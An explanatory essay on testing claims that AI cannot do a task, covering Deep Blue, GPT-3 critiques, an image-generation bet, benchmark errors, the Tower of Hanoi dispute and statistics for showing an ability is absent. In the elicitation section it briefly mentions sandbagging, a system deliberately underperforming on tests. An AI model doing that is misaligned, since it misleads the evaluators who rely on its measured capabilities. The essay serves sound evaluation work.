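Deep Blue was exactly the kind of program Hofstadter had ruled out. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, observed in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Writing after Kasparov had won a first match against the machine in 1996, Davis judged Hofstadter's prediction already disproved but "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the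 game and working out the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. Hofstadter later said that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

Hofstadter wrongly assumed that because people use general abilities to play chess well, a machine would need them too. People make the same assumption when they call a task "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require human-level AI. Deep Blue's success also gives enthusiasts reason for caution, because mastering one difficult task doesn't show that a machine is generally intelligent.

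### When a task stops counting as intelligence

AI researchers often complain that a task stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Turing noticed an early form of this. He wrote that if someone explained how a machine might do one of the things it supposedly could not, listeners would think the method "really rather base". He also compared the mind to an onion. People explain one of its operations mechanically, decide that it was only a skin around the real mind, peel it off and find another skin. He wondered whether they would ever reach anything inside.

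Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue seems to fit the complaint, since he said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. But if chess mattered as a sign of general intelligence, he was right to revise his view, just as a doctor who learns that a symptom has a harmless cause is right to stop treating it as proof of disease. He was also more interested in how people think than in what machines achieve. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him saying that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard, which was true whatever the result of the match.

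The complaint that skeptics change their standard once a machine meets it is fair when the original claim was about the task itself. A person who says that no computer will play good chess, and later says that chess never took intelligence, has avoided admitting a mistake. If people do this with every task, the claim that machines can't do anything that takes intelligence becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. Enthusiasts can also change the standard, as when they dropped physical tasks from the definition of AGI.

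By the 1960s, the computer scientist Paul Armer had suggested a remedy, naming in advance a clearly defined task that only people could do. Dreyfus quoted the idea with approval and offered his informal activities as such milestones. His defenders therefore cannot fairly say that translation or recognising distorted patterns never counted.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong with it, and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker dies. Marcus and Davis found serious problems in every area of reasoning they tried, though their sample was small because OpenAI had not given them open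 access.

Critics of GPT-3 were describing one system, not the permanent limits of AI, and their description was largely right. It is harder to establish whether later models fixed the underlying weakness. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes asking the model about a meaningless correlation involving President Trump's tweets. At first the model invented elaborate explanations about corn prices and North Korean mobile phones. Later it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post raises the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting answers to particular questions that critics had published.

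A company can fix a list of published failures without fixing whatever caused them. Marcus and Davis discouraged others from using their examples as a benchmark, because the set was unsystematic and contained errors. Today's chatbots rarely fail on questions as simple as the grape juice example, and they still have a text predictor at their core, though developers have added a great deal of other training. This is evidence against the view that text predictors could never learn such things, but it doesn't show that the more general problem has gone.

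### The bet on image generators

A bet settled in 2025 had clearer terms. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly, such as by putting a fox's lipstick on an astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. His *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* quotes a reader called Vitor, who thought the problem seemed "AI-complete" and that solving it would take a real internal model of the world.

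They bet $100 on five prompts. One described a library scene in stained glass, where a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. A model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. If by June 2025 at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts, Alexander would win. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results over the three years:

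| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Staff of Surge AI, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed that he had won |

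The winning rule was lenient. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would pass any given prompt about 65% of the time and win the bet about 77% of the time. But Alexander reports that GPT-4o's pictures were right on the first try, which is much better than the rule required. GPT-4o is a large language model extended to produce images, though some of Alexander's readers had thought that success would require a new approach beyond such models.

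In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that image generators have mastered *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures made to match them could have entered the training data, a problem known as *contamination*. Marcus asked GPT-4o four times for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed each time.

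Marcus had argued in 2022 that the general ability mattered, not particular prompts, so he wasn't moving the standard. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, questions how well the bet measures image understanding, since the prompts aren't very detailed. Alexander concedes that GPT-4o also failed a harder prompt of his own, with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. But Marcus found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 on other scenes too, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

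### Forecasts that came too early

People who expected machines to succeed soon have also been wrong, sometimes by decades. Dreyfus lists four predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. None of these predictions came true on time. In 1965 Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

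| Forecast | Made in | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fools the average questioner in at least 30% of five-minute typed conversations (Turing) | 1950 | about 2000 | Chatbots in 2000 were well short of this |
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory (Herbert Gelernter) | 1960 | 1963 | Dreyfus called it totally discredited by 1965 |
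| Machines can do any work a person can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Still not true |

Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought a working system was close, but these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. The optimists were generalising from early successes, the reverse of the error Turing described, in which sceptics generalised from early failures.

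Optimists made a smaller error of the same kind about the image bet. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on a forecasting site, shows a 90% community prediction that a model would win during 2023, but none did. Alexander, who won the bet, was also wrong to expect a solution within months.

### Claims that still stand

Marcus predicts that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in LLMs. As evidence, he gave half a dozen failures of GPT-4o that he found in less than an hour in mid-2025. He has not defined "easy", but someone could repeat his search on a new model with the same time limit.

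His best-known example has weakened since then. In June 2025 Marcus's *Image generation* reported that Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and that it could hardly draw a watch showing any time but ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements. In April 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, showed a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is one picture that someone chose to publish, so it shows that a model can now draw the scene but not how reliably.

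Other claims that still stand are harder to test. No test of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material has yet met all their conditions. LeCun points out that no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. Companies test their cars on the road, usually in limited areas, which shows where the cars work now but not what they could learn.

### What the record supports

The history looks worse for sceptics than it is. People retell the story of Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, losing to a chess program, but few people tell stories about doubters who correctly said that some machine would not work. No one has a complete list of past claims, so no one can calculate how often they failed. One success also refutes a claim that AI will *never* do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. The only "never" claims that time can settle are therefore the false ones, even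 if most "never" claims are true.

Claims with dates allow a fairer comparison, and sceptics do better on them. Dreyfus was right to doubt that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Anyone who bet against an image generator in 2023 won, but Vitor lost his three-year bet. These few cases are a reason to doubt confident timetables from either side.

The stronger evidence against "never" is the reasoning behind the past claims. Dreyfus saw one method fail on small computers and concluded that no digital computer could succeed. Hofstadter and Vitor thought a machine would need abilities like a person's, but machines managed without them or acquired enough of them through training. A claim that AI cannot do a task repeats Dreyfus's inference if it rests only on what today's systems get wrong. It also needs a reason why other methods and bigger machines would fail.

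Alexander goes further and writes that "every time" someone has said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI has done it by better pattern-matching. This also generalises from a limited sample. Machines tended to first master tasks with clear rules, plentiful examples or quick scoring, so the remaining tasks may be harder, as they were in translation. His rule also does not cover proven claims, such as Turing's theorem about the halting problem.

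## Designing a test of a task AI is said to be unable to do

People who claim that AI cannot do a task usually point to a system that failed at it. The system may lack the ability, or it may have failed because the question had no answer, the answer key was wrong, the prompt was misleading or there was too little space for the answer. A good test rules out these other explanations. It also avoids crediting a system with an ability when it has merely seen the answers.

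A tester can take seven steps, in this order:

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the task and the pass mark in advance | Moving the standard after seeing the results |
| 2. Say what "can" means | Taking a lucky answer for an ability, or a bad day for an inability |
| 3. Check that the task is solvable and the grader correct | Blaming the system for the tester's error |
| 4. Measure people on the same terms | Calling something a limit of machines when people share it |
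| 5. Elicit the system's best performance | Testing the prompt instead of the system |
| 6. Remove demands that are not part of the task | Taking a failure at something else for a failure at the task |
| 7. Check for contamination | Taking memory for ability |

### The task and the pass mark

Suppose someone claims that AI cannot plan a train journey. A tester might turn this into a definite task by giving the system a timetable, a starting station, a destination and a deadline, and asking it to list trains that would arrive in time. The tester might also set a pass mark, for example at least 90 correct journeys out of 100. Without one, enthusiasts and sceptics could disagree about whether a score of 80 was a success.

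*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other details that testers should record, including the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, any limit on answer length, who or what does the grading, and the baseline for comparison. Two people who both report on "ChatGPT" may have tested different models with different tools, so their results can differ without either having made a mistake.

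### What "can" means

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They illustrate the idea with a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability and only need better light. If he memorised the labels of all the test vases beforehand, his perfect score doesn't show that he can recognise a forgery.

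By the full definition, a model can do a task if there is at least one set of *background conditions* under which its output is reliably correct, across many questions, whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was attempting the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each word of the answer and the software around the model.

Harding and Sharadin suggest checking whether a model is trying to answer a question by changing the question. "Trying" here doesn't mean that the model wants anything. If a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34, the tester can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then reword the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34", which should not. A model instructed to always output 57 would get the original sum right but would still say 57 after the first change. The tester throws out answers that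 fail this check and measures how often the rest are correct.

If failures count only when the AI genuinely attempted the task, a defender of AI could dismiss every failure as a non-attempt. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin have testers decide in advance how to check for a genuine attempt. They warn that a result means less when few genuine attempts remain. They also concede that no check on behaviour can separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as real understanding and the perfect imitation of it in Searle's Chinese room.

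Under this definition, one set of conditions in which a model succeeds reliably is enough to show that it can do a task, whereas showing that it cannot would require ruling out every prompt, setting and tool. The writer Gwern made this point in a July 2020 reminder to users of GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

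A single correct answer doesn't show that a system can do the task, because it could be a lucky guess. A system that guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. If a tester tries 100 prompts on the same ten questions, the chance that at least one prompt scores that well is about 66%. The tester should therefore try that prompt again on new questions.

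### Faulty questions and answer keys

Before concluding that a system has failed, the tester should make sure that each question has an answer and that the grader accepts every correct one. In the train example, two routes may both arrive in time, and a grader whose answer key lists only one will mark correct answers wrong. If another AI model does the grading, Carro and colleagues advise against using one from the same family as the system being tested, because it may favour answers like its own.

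Errors are common even in well-known benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a system solves one if its repair passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set. The rest of the benchmark probably has a lower share of faults, since OpenAI looked where models did worst. But anyone who took failures on the audited problems as evidence of what AI cannot program would often have been wrong.

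In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. If every error had been a wrong answer in the key, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% before the correction. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, which has 43 problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

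Both audits suggest looking first at the questions that every system gets wrong, which will include the hardest questions and the broken ones.

### People on the same terms

If a claim is that people can do a task and AI cannot, the tester has to test people as well. In a test of journey planning, for example, people and the AI should have the same timetable, time limit and access to pen and paper or an equivalent. The tester also has to decide which people to compare the AI with, since a station clerk will plan journeys better than a tourist.

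The standard an AI must meet also depends on how testers summarise human results. ARC Prize's baseline for ARC-AGI-3, for example, leaves out anyone who gave up on a level, which makes the typical person look more efficient than they are. This is reasonable for a test of efficiency, but it sets a higher standard than an average person would meet.

### Getting the best performance

*Elicitation* means getting a system's best performance. The tester can reword the prompt, add worked examples, give the system more time to reason, let it use tools or train it further on similar tasks. The effort should be realistic, but at least as great as the tester would make to help a person understand the task.

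Testers should also remove any demand that isn't part of the claim. If the timetable is a blurred photograph, a wrong answer may mean that the system misread the image, not that it planned badly. If the answer must be in an unusual format, the system may plan the journey correctly and be marked wrong for a missing bracket. It is harder to decide which tools to allow. A notepad probably helps the system show what it can do, but a route-planning website would do the task for it. The tester should make this decision when stating the task, because sceptics and enthusiasts will disagree about it once they know the score.

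A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and then even a careful search for better prompts can underestimate it.

### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination, where a system has seen the test questions in training, makes the system look better than it is, whereas the faults described so far mostly make it look worse. Harding and Sharadin cite researchers who tested GPT-4 on a standard collection of questions about cause and effect and found that it had largely memorised them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so the benchmark had faults that could raise scores as well as faults that could lower them.

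The best protection against memorized answers is to write new questions and keep them private. A tester can also alter old questions, for instance by moving every train in a timetable by a few minutes. If the system's score drops sharply while people's scores stay the same, the system was probably relying on memory. The comparison with people matters because the change may have made the questions harder.

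A system can also score well by using a shortcut that happens to work on the test. BERT, a language model from Google, did well at deciding whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers found that they could explain most of its success with simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the sentences before it. When they wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell.

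Memory and shortcuts may be good enough for some jobs. Harding and Sharadin point out that an auctioneer could happily employ the vase inspector if the inspector only had to judge vases he had seen before. But he would lack the general ability, as would a model that can answer only the questions in its training data.

### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, Kevin Lacker asked it absurd questions and got serious answers, such as that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. A reader could easily have concluded that GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense.

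Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then rewrote the prompt. He added two examples and an introduction saying that a brilliant AI was answering and would reply "yo be real" to any nonsense question. GPT-3 began to object to such questions. According to Cammarata, GPT-3 was continuing the text as the AI in the conversation would, whether or not the answer was right. Lacker's prompt had not indicated that this AI might refuse a question.

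*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a wider trial with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only one about how to calculate the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it got wrong were questions nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

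The trial also exposed a fault in the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works, because both examples beginning with "How" had been nonsense. After the tester added two sensible "How" questions, it answered correctly. But it still rejected six of eight sensible questions that closely resembled the nonsense examples, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows. The total of 36 excludes these questions.

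Ernest Davis, who had earlier criticised GPT-3 with Marcus, suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. In June 2022, Davis (2022) tried a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer a question if it could, respond "I don't know" to a sensible question it couldn't answer, and respond "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to some sensible questions, including whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven answers it gave, five were right. Davis judged that it seemed to distinguish the three kinds of question better than chance, though not reliably, and his sample was very small.

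Lacker had shown what GPT-3 did with one prompt. Cammarata had shown that it could object to nonsense, refuting the claim that it could not. Neither had shown whether it could tell sense from nonsense, which also requires not objecting to sensible questions. The questions about rainbows work like the change from 23 to 24 in the addition example. They turn nonsense into sense while keeping most of the subject, so GPT-3's response should have changed, but it didn't. GPT-3 was therefore probably responding in part to how familiar a question looked. Davis's result supports this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that another prompt would have worked.

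### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested *reasoning models*, LLMs that write out long chains of thought before answering. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder one step at a time and have a program check every move. They gave the models four kinds:

- *Tower of Hanoi*: move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
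- *Checker Jumping*: swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping.
- *River Crossing*: get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty and mostly compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both scored almost zero on the hardest. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed. When the prompt included the solution method, the models still failed at about the same size of puzzle. They concluded that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers"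 to general reasoning.

The dispute that followed was largely about Tower of Hanoi. To move N discs, a solver must move the N − 1 smaller ones aside, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, giving 2^N − 1 for N discs. The table also shows the length of the answer at about 10 tokens a move, and how often a system that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the puzzle without a mistake.

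| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, made two main criticisms. One was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat for three, so a model scored zero even if it recognised this.

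Lawsen also objected that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't list the 32,767 moves for 15 discs. When he instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

The limit on output length doesn't explain the failures at smaller sizes. Lawsen's first version assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have reached that limit at about seven discs, close to where they failed. After readers corrected this, he put the limit at 12 or 13 discs, but most models had failed before nine. He replied that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may be true of some answers, but it doesn't explain answers that contain illegal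 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around the 40th move, long before a model ran out of space. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Why the models made mistakes is a separate question. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* argues that the Apple researchers overlooked simple, mundane explanations in favour of the grand one they were testing. An obvious candidate is a small, steady error rate. In the table above, a system that is right 99% of the time on each move usually succeeds with five discs and almost never with ten, even without any barrier to reasoning. But this explanation is also incomplete. Claude 3.7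 Sonnet made mistakes more often as the puzzle grew, getting through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests more fairly, giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of pairs, which the Apple researchers had used to set the difficulty, was a poor measure of it.

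The same team shortened the answers to Tower of Hanoi by asking for a few moves at a time, and Gemini still struggled at around eight discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let two models make one move at a time. Their software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each turn. The models no longer had to remember where the discs were, but they failed with fewer discs than before, often because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, on models that are now old.

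Both retests removed a demand that might have caused the failure, and the models still failed at Tower of Hanoi. This supports a narrow version of the original claim, that reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in these set-ups, but not a claim about AI in general. Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that a system called MAKER, which divides a long task among many separate calls to language models, completed over a million steps without a mistake. That is about the number of moves Tower of Hanoi needs with 20 discs.

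The three sides were partly testing different tasks, since writing a program for the puzzle, carrying out its steps one by one and organising many models to carry them out require different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues object to the program because the standard solution is probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without solving the puzzle. This is a fair objection, but a tester could address it by changing the rules, for instance by banning moves directly between the two outer pegs, and asking for a program that solves the new puzzle.

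Shojaee and colleagues report no human baseline, though their paper draws a conclusion about general reasoning. Marcus defends the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) but admits that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answers that people invented computers to do such long, tedious calculations reliably. That justifies disappointment in an expensive computer program. But if AGI means doing what people can do, the failure counts against a machine only if people succeed under the same conditions, and nobody in this dispute tested people.

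### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, the harness that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The standard harness allows some memory, since according to ARC Prize a model can carry forward notes it selects, but the difference between the harnesses was still important. The Next Web reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

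The 99.9% result is the better evidence of whether an AI system can learn these games because, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough. Those conditions also seem fair, since people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness is more like making a player leave the room after each turn and come back with only a page of notes.

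This holds only if the harness, the software around the model, doesn't play the game for it. Harding and Sharadin treat the harness as part of the conditions, but they suggest that a very elaborate one creates a new system. Keeping earlier reasoning and shortening long histories are general features that contain nothing about the rules of any game, so here they look more like a notebook than a route-planning website. Whether or not the harness creates a new system, an AI system has done the task, which counts against a claim that AI cannot do it.

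The 62.7% score instead shows how Astra compares with other companies' models. The standard harness is right for this comparison, even though it holds a model back, because it is the same for every model. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later pointed out that the two tests were different.

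Sol's score of 7.8% also understated what it could do. OpenAI reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game in OpenAI's own harness, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

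## How many failures show that a system cannot do a task

Even a well-designed test ends after a limited number of tries. Suppose a system tries to plan the same difficult train journey ten times and fails every time. It may be unable to plan that journey, or it may have been unlucky. A system that succeeds once in twenty tries on average has about a 60% chance of failing all ten.

### The limit after a run of failures

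Let p be the chance that the system succeeds on any one try, and assume that this chance stays the same and that the tries don't affect one another. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers treat a result as surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest success rate that a run of n failures leaves open is therefore the p for which

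(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the *95% upper limit* on the success rate. For long runs it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
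| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are too few to rule out a 25% success rate. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about ten times as many. No number of failures can show that the rate is exactly zero.

The limit means that if the true success rate were higher, a run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what else the tester knows, such as how the system does on similar tasks.

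### When a low success rate is enough

A system that succeeds 2% of the time will usually fail all of ten tries. But if each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 87% for 100 tries at 2%.

Whether a system that usually fails at a task can be said to do it depends mainly on whether someone can easily recognise a right answer. If a system writes 100 programs, a reliable set of tests can pick out one that works. The same is true of mathematical proofs that software can check. The system and the checker together do the task fairly reliably, although each success takes about 50 tries.

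If a system gives the right diagnosis about 2% of the time, someone who asks it 100 times will get about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. Without a way to check them, those 100 answers are no more useful than one. Even a good check may not be enough. If it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it will let through about two right answers and one wrong one, so about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong. Retrying also doesn't help if a wrong try does damage, as in surgery.

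Tasks with many steps often have low success rates. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 tries, which leaves an upper limit of about 2.3% on its success rate. They also calculate that a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. Such a model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 tries, but about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Their cut-off is therefore a sensible working rule but not proof of inability.

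If training raised a model's success rate on each step to 70%, the model would solve a five-step problem about 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models only on single steps of invented algebra problems, then giving them problems with two to five steps. Success on the longer problems closely tracked the product of the success rates on the steps, and the models could solve some problems that had seemed out of reach. A system that fails a long task many times in a row may therefore need only moderate improvement on each step.

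### Testing whether an ability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats "the system can't do this" as a claim to test statistically. The paper focuses on dangerous abilities, but its method works for any ability.

The tester chooses a threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would matter, and assumes that the system's true rate is at least that high. After n tries with k successes, the tester calculates how probable k or fewer successes would be if the rate were exactly p₀. If that probability is below 5%, the tester concludes that the rate is below p₀. The test is *one-sided* because only unusually few successes count as evidence against the assumption.

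With a threshold of 1%, the tester needs 299 tries if none succeeds, or 473 if one does. The longer test has a better chance of reaching the right conclusion, which is called its *power*. A system with a true success rate of 0.1%, far below the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 tries, and a single success would make the shorter test inconclusive. It has only an 8% chance of succeeding more than once in 473 tries. For this system, the power is therefore 74% for the shorter test and 92% for the longer one.

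Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no sign of an ability were underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support the policy claims made from them. The systems may still have lacked those abilities. The finding also depends on the success-rate threshold, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi inferred from the policy claims, so someone who cared only about higher success rates might find the same data sufficient.

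#### Stopping early

They also propose a *sequential* test, which lets the tester look at the results after every try and stop once the evidence is strong enough. It compares two possible success rates, for example 1% and 0.1%:

1. The tester starts with a score of 1.
2. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because failure is slightly more probable at the lower rate.
3. Each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
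4. If the score reaches 18, the tester concludes that the rate is below 1%. If it falls to about 0.105, the tester concludes that it is not.

These stopping points keep the chance of wrongly declaring an ability absent at about 5%, and the chance of missing a real absence at about 10%. A run of 320 failures reaches the stopping point of 18, which is about a third fewer tries than the 473 in the fixed test with similar power. Making up for a single success takes about 254 further failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential test saves up to 40% of trials on average when the ability is absent. A system with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so no test with a 5% error rate can declare the ability absent in fewer than 299 tries.

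Testers can't save tries in the same way by running an ordinary test and stopping when they like the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that the usual limits don't account for this. In an extreme case, a tester might run batches of 100 tries and report only the first batch without a success. A system that succeeds on 3% of tries has a 5% chance of failing every try in a given batch, but a 39% chance of doing so in at least one of ten batches.

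#### Testing many abilities

Testing many abilities at once creates a similar problem. Suppose a system can do 20 tasks, each at exactly the threshold rate, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the ability absent. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which allows each test only a 0.25% chance of a mistake. With a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of failures needed from 299 to 597 per ability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the *Simes* correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard further down the list.

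### How much evidence a clean record provides

Kaur calculates how much a record of only failures should change someone's estimate of a system's success rate. Suppose someone thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. A run of 520 failures has a 59% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one. Because the run is likely at either rate, it lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the run has a 0.5% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 7.4% chance at the lower one, and it lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 7%.

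Failing every attempt is strong evidence against an ability that would show up fairly often, but almost no evidence against one that would show up rarely. Kaur examined eight sets of test questions, the largest with 2,100. Seven were large enough that failing every question would rule out a success rate of 1%, but none was large enough to rule out 0.1%.

### What the calculations assume

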